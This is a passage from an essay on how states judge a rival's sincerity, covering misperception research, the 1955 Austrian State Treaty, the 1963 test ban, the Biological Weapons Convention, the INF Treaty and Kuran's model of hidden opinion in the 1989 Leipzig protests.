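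Osgood hoped that many weak signals would add up. By Bayes' rule, four gestures, each twice as likely from a changed rival as from a deceiver, would raise the estimated probability that the rival has changed from 10 to 64 per cent. But this works only if the gestures are independent evidence. A deceiver who has decided on a peace campaign will probably make all four, in which case the last three add very little. Osgood's insistence on continuing without an immediate reward partly addresses this problem, since a deceiver should lose patience sooner than a sincere rival.

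### Fitting the evidence to an existing image

Robert Jervis thought that Osgood and writers like him offered little evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union was a basically satisfied power that acted aggressively out of fear. But in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he agreed that they had found a real problem. His first hypothesis was that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already have, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and their confidence is high. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and some at first mistook them for ordinary cards.

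Jervis did not think this habit was necessarily irrational. An astronomer who abandoned a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress, although Lalande missed the chance to discover Neptune in 1795 because he assumed that a star's apparent movement was his own error. A government also has to allow for the possibility that the other side is planting evidence. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each ambiguous event to his own beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did. Even so, Jervis thought that scholars and decision-makers err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too readily.

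The best-known study of one such image concerns John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) coded Dulles's speeches, press conferences, testimony to Congress and other public statements on four scales, which measured how friendly he thought Soviet policy was, how strong and how successful he thought the Soviet Union was, and how good or bad he thought it was in general. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker or less successful, but his general opinion of it hardly changed. According to Johnson and Tierney (2019) in *Bad World*, Dulles therefore took signs of accommodation as signs of weakness, which justified more pressure. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he told reporters that he would rather have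 the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

One objection to Holsti's evidence is that Dulles's public statements may not have reflected his beliefs, since he had allies to hold together and defence budgets to get through Congress. Archival work partly supports Holsti. In *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, Ullrich (2014) concludes that most American policymakers rejected signals of change for three years after Stalin's death, mainly because they still saw his successors as Stalinists. Domestic politics, allies and public opinion also played a part. But Ullrich finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower changed their minds during 1956, after the Soviet party congress at which Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin.

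Leaders and intelligence agencies also look at different evidence. *Knowing the Adversary* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2014) compares British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American judgements of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, and picked out signals that fit what they already believed. Intelligence agencies relied on what they were trained to count, mostly weapons and forces. An agency that infers intentions from arsenals will be slow to notice a diplomatic turn, because the weapons can stay in place when the diplomacy changes. This fits Israel in November 1977, when the politicians who had talked with Sadat believed him sooner than the generals did. But personal impressions can also mislead, as Chamberlain's impressions of Hitler did.

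### Why bad news weighs more

Images can be too friendly as well as too hostile, so Jervis's argument alone does not explain why suspicion is the more common mistake. Johnson and Tierney think the explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. In the laboratory, people find one angry face among happy ones faster than one happy face among angry ones. When subjects were asked how many lives a murderer would have to save, at the risk of his own, to be forgiven, their median answer was 25. In some studies, bad information had four or five times the effect of good information.

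Johnson and Tierney follow the bias through three stages of a conflict. Before it starts, leaders exaggerate threats. During it, loss aversion makes them gamble rather than accept even a modest defeat. Afterwards, they learn more from failures than from successes. Johnson and Tierney's main case is Germany in the First World War.

- **Before the war.** Berlin took French and Russian rearmament as preparation for an attack, although both countries were largely reacting to Germany's own army bill of 1913, which added 117,000 men. German leaders gave little weight to the times France and Russia had failed to support each other, or to an economy that made more steel than Britain, France and Russia together. They rarely explored détente as a way to split the opposing coalition.
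- **During the war.** As the situation worsened in 1916, the government increased its war aims. In 1917 it gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped to bring in the United States, and in 1918 on a spring offensive that cost 700,000 German casualties.
- **After the war.** Several hundred German officers studied what had gone wrong, while the victorious British and French armies changed much less.

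The case illustrates the theory better than it tests it, and Johnson and Tierney call it a "plausibility probe" meant to justify further research. The case also contains a great deal of optimism, such as Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's expectation in 1914 that the war would last three or four months. Johnson and Tierney explain this by arguing that people overrate both the dangers that others pose and their own ability to handle them, which would make a rival's overture look untrustworthy and unnecessary.

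Loss aversion makes agreements harder, since each side feels what it gives up more keenly than what it gets, but it can also produce a breakthrough. Johnson and Tierney note that leaders accept painful policy changes more readily to avert a loss than to make an equal gain, so a rival in trouble may offer more than its past behaviour suggests. Leaders also learn unevenly from failure. Western leaders know that it was a mistake to trust Hitler at Munich, but few could name a peace offer that their own country wrongly ignored.

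In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that decades of experiments had uncovered and found that all of them favoured hawks. People overrate their chances of winning. They blame an opponent's hostility on character and their own on circumstances. They value a proposal less because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers told them that it came from the Palestinians. Some discount for the source is sensible, because an opponent's draft may contain a trap, but these subjects could read the terms themselves. Kahneman and Renshon did not claim that hawks are always wrong. Their list may be less one-sided than it looks, since fear of losses can stop a leader from starting a war.

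### When caution is reasonable

Suspicion makes sense if wrongly trusting an enemy, which may lose a state a war, is much worse than missing an opportunity by wrongly distrusting it. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast for the same reason. Johnson and Tierney counter that states often exaggerate threats enough to harm themselves, through arms races and lost chances of reconciliation. They add that archives contain little evidence of leaders deliberately giving bad news too much weight.

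Unequal harms justify caution in how a government acts, but they do not justify lowering its estimate of a rival's sincerity. If wrongly trusting a rival would do ten times as much harm as wrongly rebuffing it, a government should disarm only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that the rival is sincere. An estimate of 69 per cent is too low to justify disarming, but the analyst should still report 69. Smaller steps can be justified at a much lower probability. If holding talks risks one unit and might gain nine, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is sincere is enough. Officials who are right not to disarm make a mistake if they lower the estimate to match that decision, because the lower estimate can also make talks look unjustified.

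Laboratory findings about individuals may also not apply to governments. Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that psychology can apply to organisations "only with great care". Johnson and Tierney see little reason to think that political elites escape these habits, and suspect that stress makes them worse. But they expect democracies to correct these habits better than dictatorships do, because more people take part in the debate.

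Organisations can produce the same suspicion even when their members are unbiased. Johnson and Tierney quote Miroslav Nincic's study of American opinion during the Cold War, which found that voters punished a leader far more for underreacting to a Soviet threat than for overreacting. An official who knows this has a career reason to doubt a peace offer.

### The Austrian State Treaty

The Soviet moves of 1953–55 are a good test of these ideas because Western officials recorded their doubts as events unfolded. After the Second World War the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each occupied part of Austria. Bischof's *Cold War Miracle* counts some 400 meetings over eight years on a treaty to end the occupation. The West was not always sincere either. In 1952 Washington offered Moscow a short draft that left out the payments the Soviets expected for former German property. Bischof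 describes the offer as a propaganda manoeuvre that the Kremlin predictably ignored. Western officials knew from their own practice that a government can make an offer it wants refused.

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors began to talk of peace. In a speech that April, Eisenhower asked them to prove their sincerity with deeds, including signing an Austrian treaty. Instead, in Berlin in February 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made agreement harder. Time reported that he now wanted occupation troops to stay in Austria until the powers had signed a German peace treaty and settled the dispute over Trieste.

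A year later Molotov stopped linking an Austrian settlement to Germany in talks with Austria's ambassador in Moscow. Western governments were about to complete the Paris Agreements, under which West Germany would rearm and join NATO. Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, quotes Geoffrey Harrison, the British official responsible for Austria, comparing the Austrians to the biblical Gadarene swine rushing over a precipice. Harrison told their ambassador in London that the West had often been "led up the garden path". His colleagues thought Moscow wanted to lure the West into four-power talks, raise the German question there and delay the Paris Agreements.

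Their suspicion was sound because events could prove it wrong. If Moscow was using Austria as bait to keep West Germany out of NATO, it would lose interest once West Germany joined. In April the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, led a delegation to Moscow and won the promise of a treaty in return for neutrality. Bischof reports that Britain's representative in Vienna found the communiqué too good to be true. West Germany's membership took effect on 5 May, but Molotov still signed the Austrian treaty on 15 May, and the occupation forces had left by late October.

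In March, an official might have thought the offer was three times as likely to be bait as genuine. Perhaps a government laying bait would still have signed after 5 May one time in twenty, and a sincere one nine times in ten. On these rough figures, the signature should have raised the official's estimate of the chance that the offer was genuine from 25 to about 86 per cent.

On 21 April, CIA director Allen Dulles, the secretary of state's brother, told the National Security Council, the president's main forum on foreign policy, that the Soviet offer was not a bluff and that Moscow would sign as soon as it could. He called it the most significant Soviet move since the end of the war. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 245th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's final comment that the "gambit" had Germany as its real target. Official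 American policy was still to "vigorously resist" Austrian neutrality.

Once the offer had proved genuine, allied officials debated what it meant. John Foster Dulles told the council on 19 May that Western toughness had produced the successes in Germany and Austria, Bischof notes. Holsti described this reasoning, in which a concession is taken as proof that pressure works. According to a U.S. State Department record, when the allied ministers discussed the treaty, Turkey saw a plan for a weakly armed neutral belt across Europe that Moscow could later attack, and the Dutch thought that Soviet aims had not changed.

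These ministers had a case, because Moscow gave up less than it seemed to. Austria agreed to pay 150 million dollars in goods for the property, and its neutrality kept it out of NATO and weakened the defence of Italy's eastern frontier. Leaving Austria removed the legal pretext for keeping Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania, which was to guard the supply lines, but the Warsaw Pact, signed on 14 May, the day before the Austrian treaty, provided a new one. In November 1956 Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising. The Dutch were largely right about Soviet aims, but it did not follow that the Austrian offer was a trick, and Moscow kept to the treaty. Détente needs only a rival who will keep a particular bargain, so an analyst who waits for the rival's aims to change will miss most of the agreements on offer.

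Dulles may also have been more open than Holsti portrays him. In Berlin in 1954 he told Molotov that Washington could accept an Austria that freely chose to be neutral, as Switzerland had. Some historians consider this a ploy, but Stourzh (2007), in *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955*, argues from earlier American records that Dulles meant it, and points out that the Soviets were the first to take up his remark.

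Austria got its treaty despite Western disbelief, because the Austrians negotiated without waiting for their protectors to be convinced. The National Security Council never determined what Moscow intended, but it decided that the United States could not risk being the only power blocking a treaty and authorized Dulles to negotiate one.

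## Arms control agreements reached after long deadlock

Austria waited eight years for its State Treaty, and then the Soviet Union agreed to it within about three months. Arms control talks often go the same way. Negotiators repeat their positions for years, reporters and officials stop expecting anything, and then one side gives way on a single point and the parties finish the text in weeks. Outsiders are surprised because they could not see most of the change, which was in the terms each government would privately have accepted.

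### A bargaining range in numbers

Suppose two rivals, North and South, want to ban a weapon and disagree only about how many inspections a year South will allow on its territory. North has a private minimum it would accept, and South has a private maximum. They can agree only if South's maximum is at least as high as North's minimum, in which case the numbers from North's minimum to South's maximum make up the bargaining range.

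| Year | North demands in public | North's private minimum | South's private maximum | South offers in public | Possible treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 2 | None (gap of 9) |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 2 | None (gap of 5) |
| 5 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 2 | None (gap of 1) |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 or 7 inspections |

In the first five years, the two governments narrow the gap between their real limits from nine inspections to one, while their public positions stay the same. In the sixth year, each gives up one more inspection and a treaty becomes possible. Neither announces its real limit, because once North admits that it would accept seven inspections, South has no reason to offer eight.

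A forecaster who reads only the public positions will predict failure every year and be right five times out of six. In many disputes the forecast stays right because the private limits never meet. But outsiders cannot tell a gap of one between those limits from a gap of nine, so the length of a deadlock is poor evidence of how far apart the sides are. Even when the limits overlap, talks can fail because both sides hold out for better terms. Negotiators can also break a deadlock by changing what the treaty covers so that the disputed number no longer matters.

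### The test ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. The three governments suspended testing and opened talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Scientists from both blocs had reported that summer that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small one shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does.

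Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought they would be spies. If Moscow had let them in, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American leaders did hope that inspectors would help to open up Soviet society. The figures below come from the declassified papers collected in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

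| Date | Inspections a year that the West wanted | Inspections a year that Moscow would allow |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None by the end of the year |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 in the talks, but 5 in private | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | No figure proposed | None |

In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, to settle at five inspections. The real gap was then two inspections, while the public positions were at least five apart. On 22 May, according to a summary by Realtime1960s, Kennedy was still telling reporters that he would not go below seven. Burr and Montford doubt that the two sides would have reached a treaty even if they had split the difference, because they also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

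Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. After underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. They had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates correctly challenged the figures, but the analysis was so secret that nobody found the error for years. By July 1962 new research had lowered the estimate, and Washington reduced the number of inspections it wanted. The seismology would have given outsiders better grounds than speeches did for expecting the American position to change.

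The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and in the letters that ended it both leaders wrote that they wanted progress on arms control. In December Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection. The talks then got worse, although both leaders wanted a treaty more than they had before the crisis. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and an aide who was present backed him up. Khrushchev therefore thought he had met an American offer that was then withdrawn. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to the number of inspections.

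Kennedy's public forecasts became more pessimistic as a result. In March, Time reported that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, on Papers Past, reports that in April Khrushchev reacted coolly to a new Western proposal and the president was not "overly sanguine". At the 8 May press conference, a reporter said the general feeling was that the prospects were zero. Kennedy was not hopeful either. He said the two sides had seemed to be moving towards a treaty in December and now seemed to be moving away from it.

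Meanwhile Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were writing to one another in secret. They agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained, and he called for an easing of the Cold War. Khrushchev thought it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

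Western forecasters hardly changed their expectations. The *New York Times* remarked that "No magic wand was waved yesterday", according to Papers Past. The New Zealand newspaper The Press, in its editorial *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), gave more weight to Khrushchev's agreement to talk at all, which it called surprising. Averell Harriman, the veteran diplomat Kennedy chose to lead the American team, told colleagues on 13 June that he was not optimistic. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account of how the mission came about, adds that others at the meeting doubted whether a partial ban was worth having. A week after the meeting, the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, questioned whether Moscow would ever accept less than a complete ban.

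Khrushchev was already retreating. Around mid-June he mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, who told Washington and NATO. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When the talks opened on 15 July, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to the partial ban. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon agreed that the test ban need not wait for it. By 18 July White House officials were complaining that their own delegation had caught "pact fever". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* shows them agreeing that the Russians would accept American terms if Washington waited. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

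The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. On the day the talks opened, the Soviet Union lowered its maximum to zero, leaving them further apart than they had been in January. They reached agreement by banning only the tests that could be detected without inspectors. An explosion in the open air produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. When Moscow resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost as it happened. Each side could therefore monitor such a ban from outside the other's borders. Proposals for agreements on AI raise the same question of what a rival can check from a distance.

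Washington and London had offered bans of this kind in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and Moscow had refused each time. The text of July 1963 was the Western draft of August 1962 with two changes. The treaty had therefore been available for eleven months, and it was agreed when Khrushchev stopped insisting on all or nothing. Duncan Wilson, a British official who took part in the talks, attributed the shift equally to anxiety about China, a wish to save money, and a real desire to relax tension. Barnett passed this view on to Washington in *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*. Moscow was quarrelling bitterly with Beijing that summer, and a test ban would isolate the Chinese, who were about to build a bomb. Ormsby-Gore doubted that the Soviets would retreat, but he said in June that the outcome would depend on their talks with China, which proved a better guide than the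 number of inspections in dispute.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did less than its supporters had hoped. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support it on condition that Washington kept up an aggressive programme of underground tests. The arms race continued underground, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere.

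### The biological weapons ban

On biological weapons, too, negotiators broke a deadlock by splitting the question, but they left out inspections without removing the need for them.

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He asked for nothing in return, a method that George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev used for short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons, which was much harder to agree on because the West would not give up its chemical weapons. At the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, the American delegate said Nixon's decision had taken nine months of study and expressed disappointment that other key countries were not ready to follow.

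The press expected no change in the Soviet position. On 20 February 1971 the *Washington Post* ran a report headlined "Soviets to Press for Gas Germs Ban" (CBW Events, *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). On 30 March the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft treaty that covered only germs and toxins and closely resembled the British one. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (The Press, 1971) called this a "sudden change in policy" after two years of criticism. Reporters noticed that it coincided with the opening of the Communist Party Congress in Moscow (CBW Events). In a letter, an official at the United Nations in Geneva attributed the change to the West's refusal to ban chemical weapons, saying the Eastern countries had decided that a partial agreement was better than none (Meselson Archive, 1971).

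The one hint came from the Soviet ambassador at the talks. According to a U.S. State Department memorandum, he had suggested that his government might shift once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas and germs in war. Moscow dropped its demand four years before Washington ratified the protocol in 1975, so even someone who took the hint seriously would have expected the change too late.

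Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, as *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) points out, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and ratified it, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued after the convention.

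Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme before he moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had taken Nixon's renunciation of such weapons for a cover story. The renunciation was sincere, but they prepared as if it were a trick. Western observers who expected in February 1971 that the deadlock would last were wrong about the treaty, while those who doubted Soviet good faith were right about what came after. Signing a treaty that nobody can verify is very weak evidence that a state will comply, so an analyst could have raised the odds of a treaty in March 1971 without raising the odds that Moscow would keep it.

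### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In the later 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles on land. The Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not, so the Soviet Union would have scrapped existing weapons in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones. Critics concluded that Reagan's officials had designed the offer to be refused. The Soviet Union did refuse it, and its delegates walked out of the Geneva talks in the autumn of 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive.

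In January 1986 Gorbachev, who had come to power ten months earlier, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages, the first of which would remove medium-range missiles from Europe. The plan came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that its drafters wanted it for propaganda and bargaining and, like the drafters of the zero option, thought the other side would almost certainly refuse. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces.

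Gorbachev was serious about the abolition plan, however, and Reagan was inclined to believe him. When some advisers wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt, Reagan wrote in his diary, "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them." Most of his own officials and nearly all the allies opposed abolition, and his formal reply addressed only the medium-range missiles. Each government had now put forward a proposal that its own drafters expected the other to reject. An analyst could have been right about the drafters' cynicism and still have missed that the two leaders were prepared to act on the proposals.

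In May 1986 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, judged the US and Soviet positions on missile defence apparently irreconcilable in its briefing *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. It expected little tangible progress unless Moscow changed its attitude. The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, partly in space, which Gorbachev wanted to stop. The briefing advised Washington to stand firm until Moscow met five conditions, including dropping the link between missile cuts and SDI and accepting adequate verification.

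At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count and to cut or even eliminate the Soviet missiles in Asia. He had in effect accepted the zero option. But he tied it to limits on SDI, which Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The two sides could have signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that weekend if the talks had covered nothing else, but outsiders saw only that the talks had collapsed.

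Over the winter, the link to SDI lost its purpose. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe that the system would work, and Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, urged his government to stop letting SDI block the talks. Gorbachev had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986, but he kept the link for almost another year. A memorandum of 25 February 1987 from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev finally persuaded him. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president, he had to settle the medium-range missiles first. The Politburo approved the next day, and on 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on the medium-range missiles separately.

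In late March Moscow proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, but Gorbachev was now proposing more than the Americans had asked for or were ready to allow on their own territory.

Gorbachev's next concession caused a row at home. In April he accepted a demand from George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, that the treaty also cover the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet army had tested only to 400 kilometres, short of the treaty's lower limit of 500. He kept Akhromeyev out of the room when he did so. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May a young West German, Mathias Rust, landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. Savranskaya and Blanton report from Soviet files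 that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, which put it within the treaty's range, and that officials proposed not to tell the Americans.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country inspected the other's compliance. Moscow had badly wanted the American Pershing II missiles removed, and Gorbachev had described them as "a gun pressed to our temple".

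Supporters of the Heritage Foundation's advice could say that it worked, because within a year Moscow had met two of the five conditions on medium-range missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, disagreed, writing that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" by making Moscow dig in. Yakovlev's memorandum doesn't fit either account very well, since its argument was based on how little time Reagan had left. As a forecast, the Heritage briefing was strictly correct, because it said what Moscow would have to do and Moscow did it. It was also right about long-range weapons, on which Reagan never got his treaty. But it gave no hint that a Soviet change was likely, or that the medium-range missiles might go first.

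### What an observer could have followed

| | Test ban | Biological weapons | Medium-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Soviet offer on verification | December 1962, withdrawn in July 1963 | None | March 1987 |
| Soviet linkage dropped | 2 July 1963: underground tests left for later | 30 March 1971: germs separated from gas | 28 February 1987: missiles separated from SDI |
| Time from dropped linkage to signature | 34 days | About a year | About nine months |

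In all three cases, the best sign of a coming agreement was that a government stopped making it conditional on another issue. The same was true in Austria, where Molotov had stopped tying the treaty to Germany. A government that drops such a condition has usually decided that it wants the smaller deal for its own sake. The sign is easy to read because the government has to give it in public or at the negotiating table. Washington read it quickly in 1963. The partial ban got much more serious attention after Khrushchev's speech of 2 July, and within about two weeks the president's advisers were confident of a treaty. Washington's main failure came in the two months before the speech.

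Verification offers misled observers more often. Moscow offered three inspections in 1960 and none in 1961. Its December 1962 offer led only to a dispute over what Dean had said. The March 1987 offer was different because it went beyond the American demand. It also came after Gorbachev had dropped the link to SDI.

New negotiators are even weaker evidence of a coming agreement. Kennedy's choice of Harriman showed that he took the Moscow talks seriously, and Gorbachev's replacement of Sokolov removed a man who would have fought the treaty. But governments often change their negotiators. Kennedy himself was new in 1961, and the test-ban talks still produced no agreement for two years.

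A government can restore a linkage it has dropped. The Heritage Foundation noted in 1986 that Moscow had effectively separated the missiles in Europe from long-range weapons in October 1985, but Gorbachev tied them together again at Reykjavik. Picking three successful treaties and looking backwards also makes the signs of a coming agreement seem more reliable than they were. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in central Europe. Five years later the Eastern side gave up a long-held objection and accepted equal ceilings in principle, a concession as large as Khrushchev's in 1963. The delegates then argued for a decade about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. They closed the talks in February 1989 without a treaty, two months after Gorbachev announced that he would unilaterally cut half a million Soviet troops.

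## Hidden opinion and the sudden fall of regimes

By the end of 1989, the Communist parties of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had lost power, and the soldiers whom the Vienna delegates had tried to count had not fought to save them. Western governments could estimate the number of those soldiers, but they could not know how many East Germans or Czechs, soldiers or civilians, would stop pretending to support their rulers once they saw others stop.

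The economist Timur Kuran calls this pretence preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views in public out of fear or convenience. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. The paper came out about seven months before the Berlin Wall opened and drew its examples from earlier revolutions. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar fell within weeks. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah of Iran would survive the unrest. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out, and the Shah left Iran in January.

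### Why people hide what they think

People in Kuran's model decide whether to protest by weighing the rewards and punishments for openly siding with a camp, which depend on the camp's size, and the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold. They do not base the decision on which government would be better, because one person's choice changes so little.

This gives each person a tipping point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publicly siding with the government is worth 10 points when everyone supports it, and proportionally less as its support shrinks. Siding with the opposition works the same way, and people with firm views get another 8 points for expressing them honestly. When 10 per cent of the population openly opposes the government, a convinced opponent gets 9 points for publicly supporting it and 9 for opposing it (1 for siding with the opposition and 8 for honesty).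 If the opposition grows any larger, opposing the government is worth more points, so this person's threshold is 10 per cent.

| | Threshold under full pressure | Threshold after the government relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced opponent | 10% | 0% |
| Person with no firm view | 50% | 38% |
| Convinced supporter | 90% | 88% |

In the right-hand column, siding with a government that everyone supports is worth only 6 points, perhaps because the police have stopped harassing critics, so the convinced opponent will now protest alone. Kuran thought something like this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials to forestall American pressure over human rights. Tocqueville noticed the same thing in France and concluded that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. The bottom row fits the Iranians who stood by the Shah at great risk after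 he left.

### Ten people

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe and illustrated it with a simplified society of ten people. Each person will protest once a certain percentage of the ten are already protesting. In society A, these thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 per cent are protesting. The next two people need 20 per cent, so nobody else joins.

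Society B is the same except that the second person's threshold is 10 instead of 20. The second person now joins the first, which raises the share protesting to 20 per cent and brings in the third. That makes 30 per cent, enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Only the person who will wait for everybody stays at home. A visitor could not tell the two societies apart before anyone protests, or even when the first protester is alone in the square.

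| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| C | 0, then 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 1 |

Society C, an additional example, is by far the most ready to revolt on average, but stays quiet because nobody is willing to be the second person to act. This is a problem for theories that attribute revolutions to the depth of discontent. Kuran cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes cascade models as ones in which a trigger can fail in one instance and an identical trigger can set off a mass revolt in another.

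The Arab uprisings began with a spark of this kind, the self-immolation of the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi in December 2010. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran pointed out that dozens of earlier self-immolations had led to nothing, but that someone had filmed this one and enough Tunisians recognised their own lives in it for protests to spread.

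### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

East Germans had reason to have high thresholds for joining protests. In June 1953 half a million of them had revolted, and the authorities had crushed the revolt by force. No mass demonstrations followed until 1989. Through the 1980s a small congregation met on Mondays at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989 some 1,200 people gathered there, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Estimates of the later crowds vary widely, but all show growth.

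| Monday | Approximate crowd in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | more than 200,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

Katharina Steinhäuser, a protester, describes her own threshold for joining almost exactly in the Goethe-Institut's *Autumn '89*. When she heard that thousands were marching in Leipzig, a city of about 530,000 people, she thought, "Now you can no longer stand aside."

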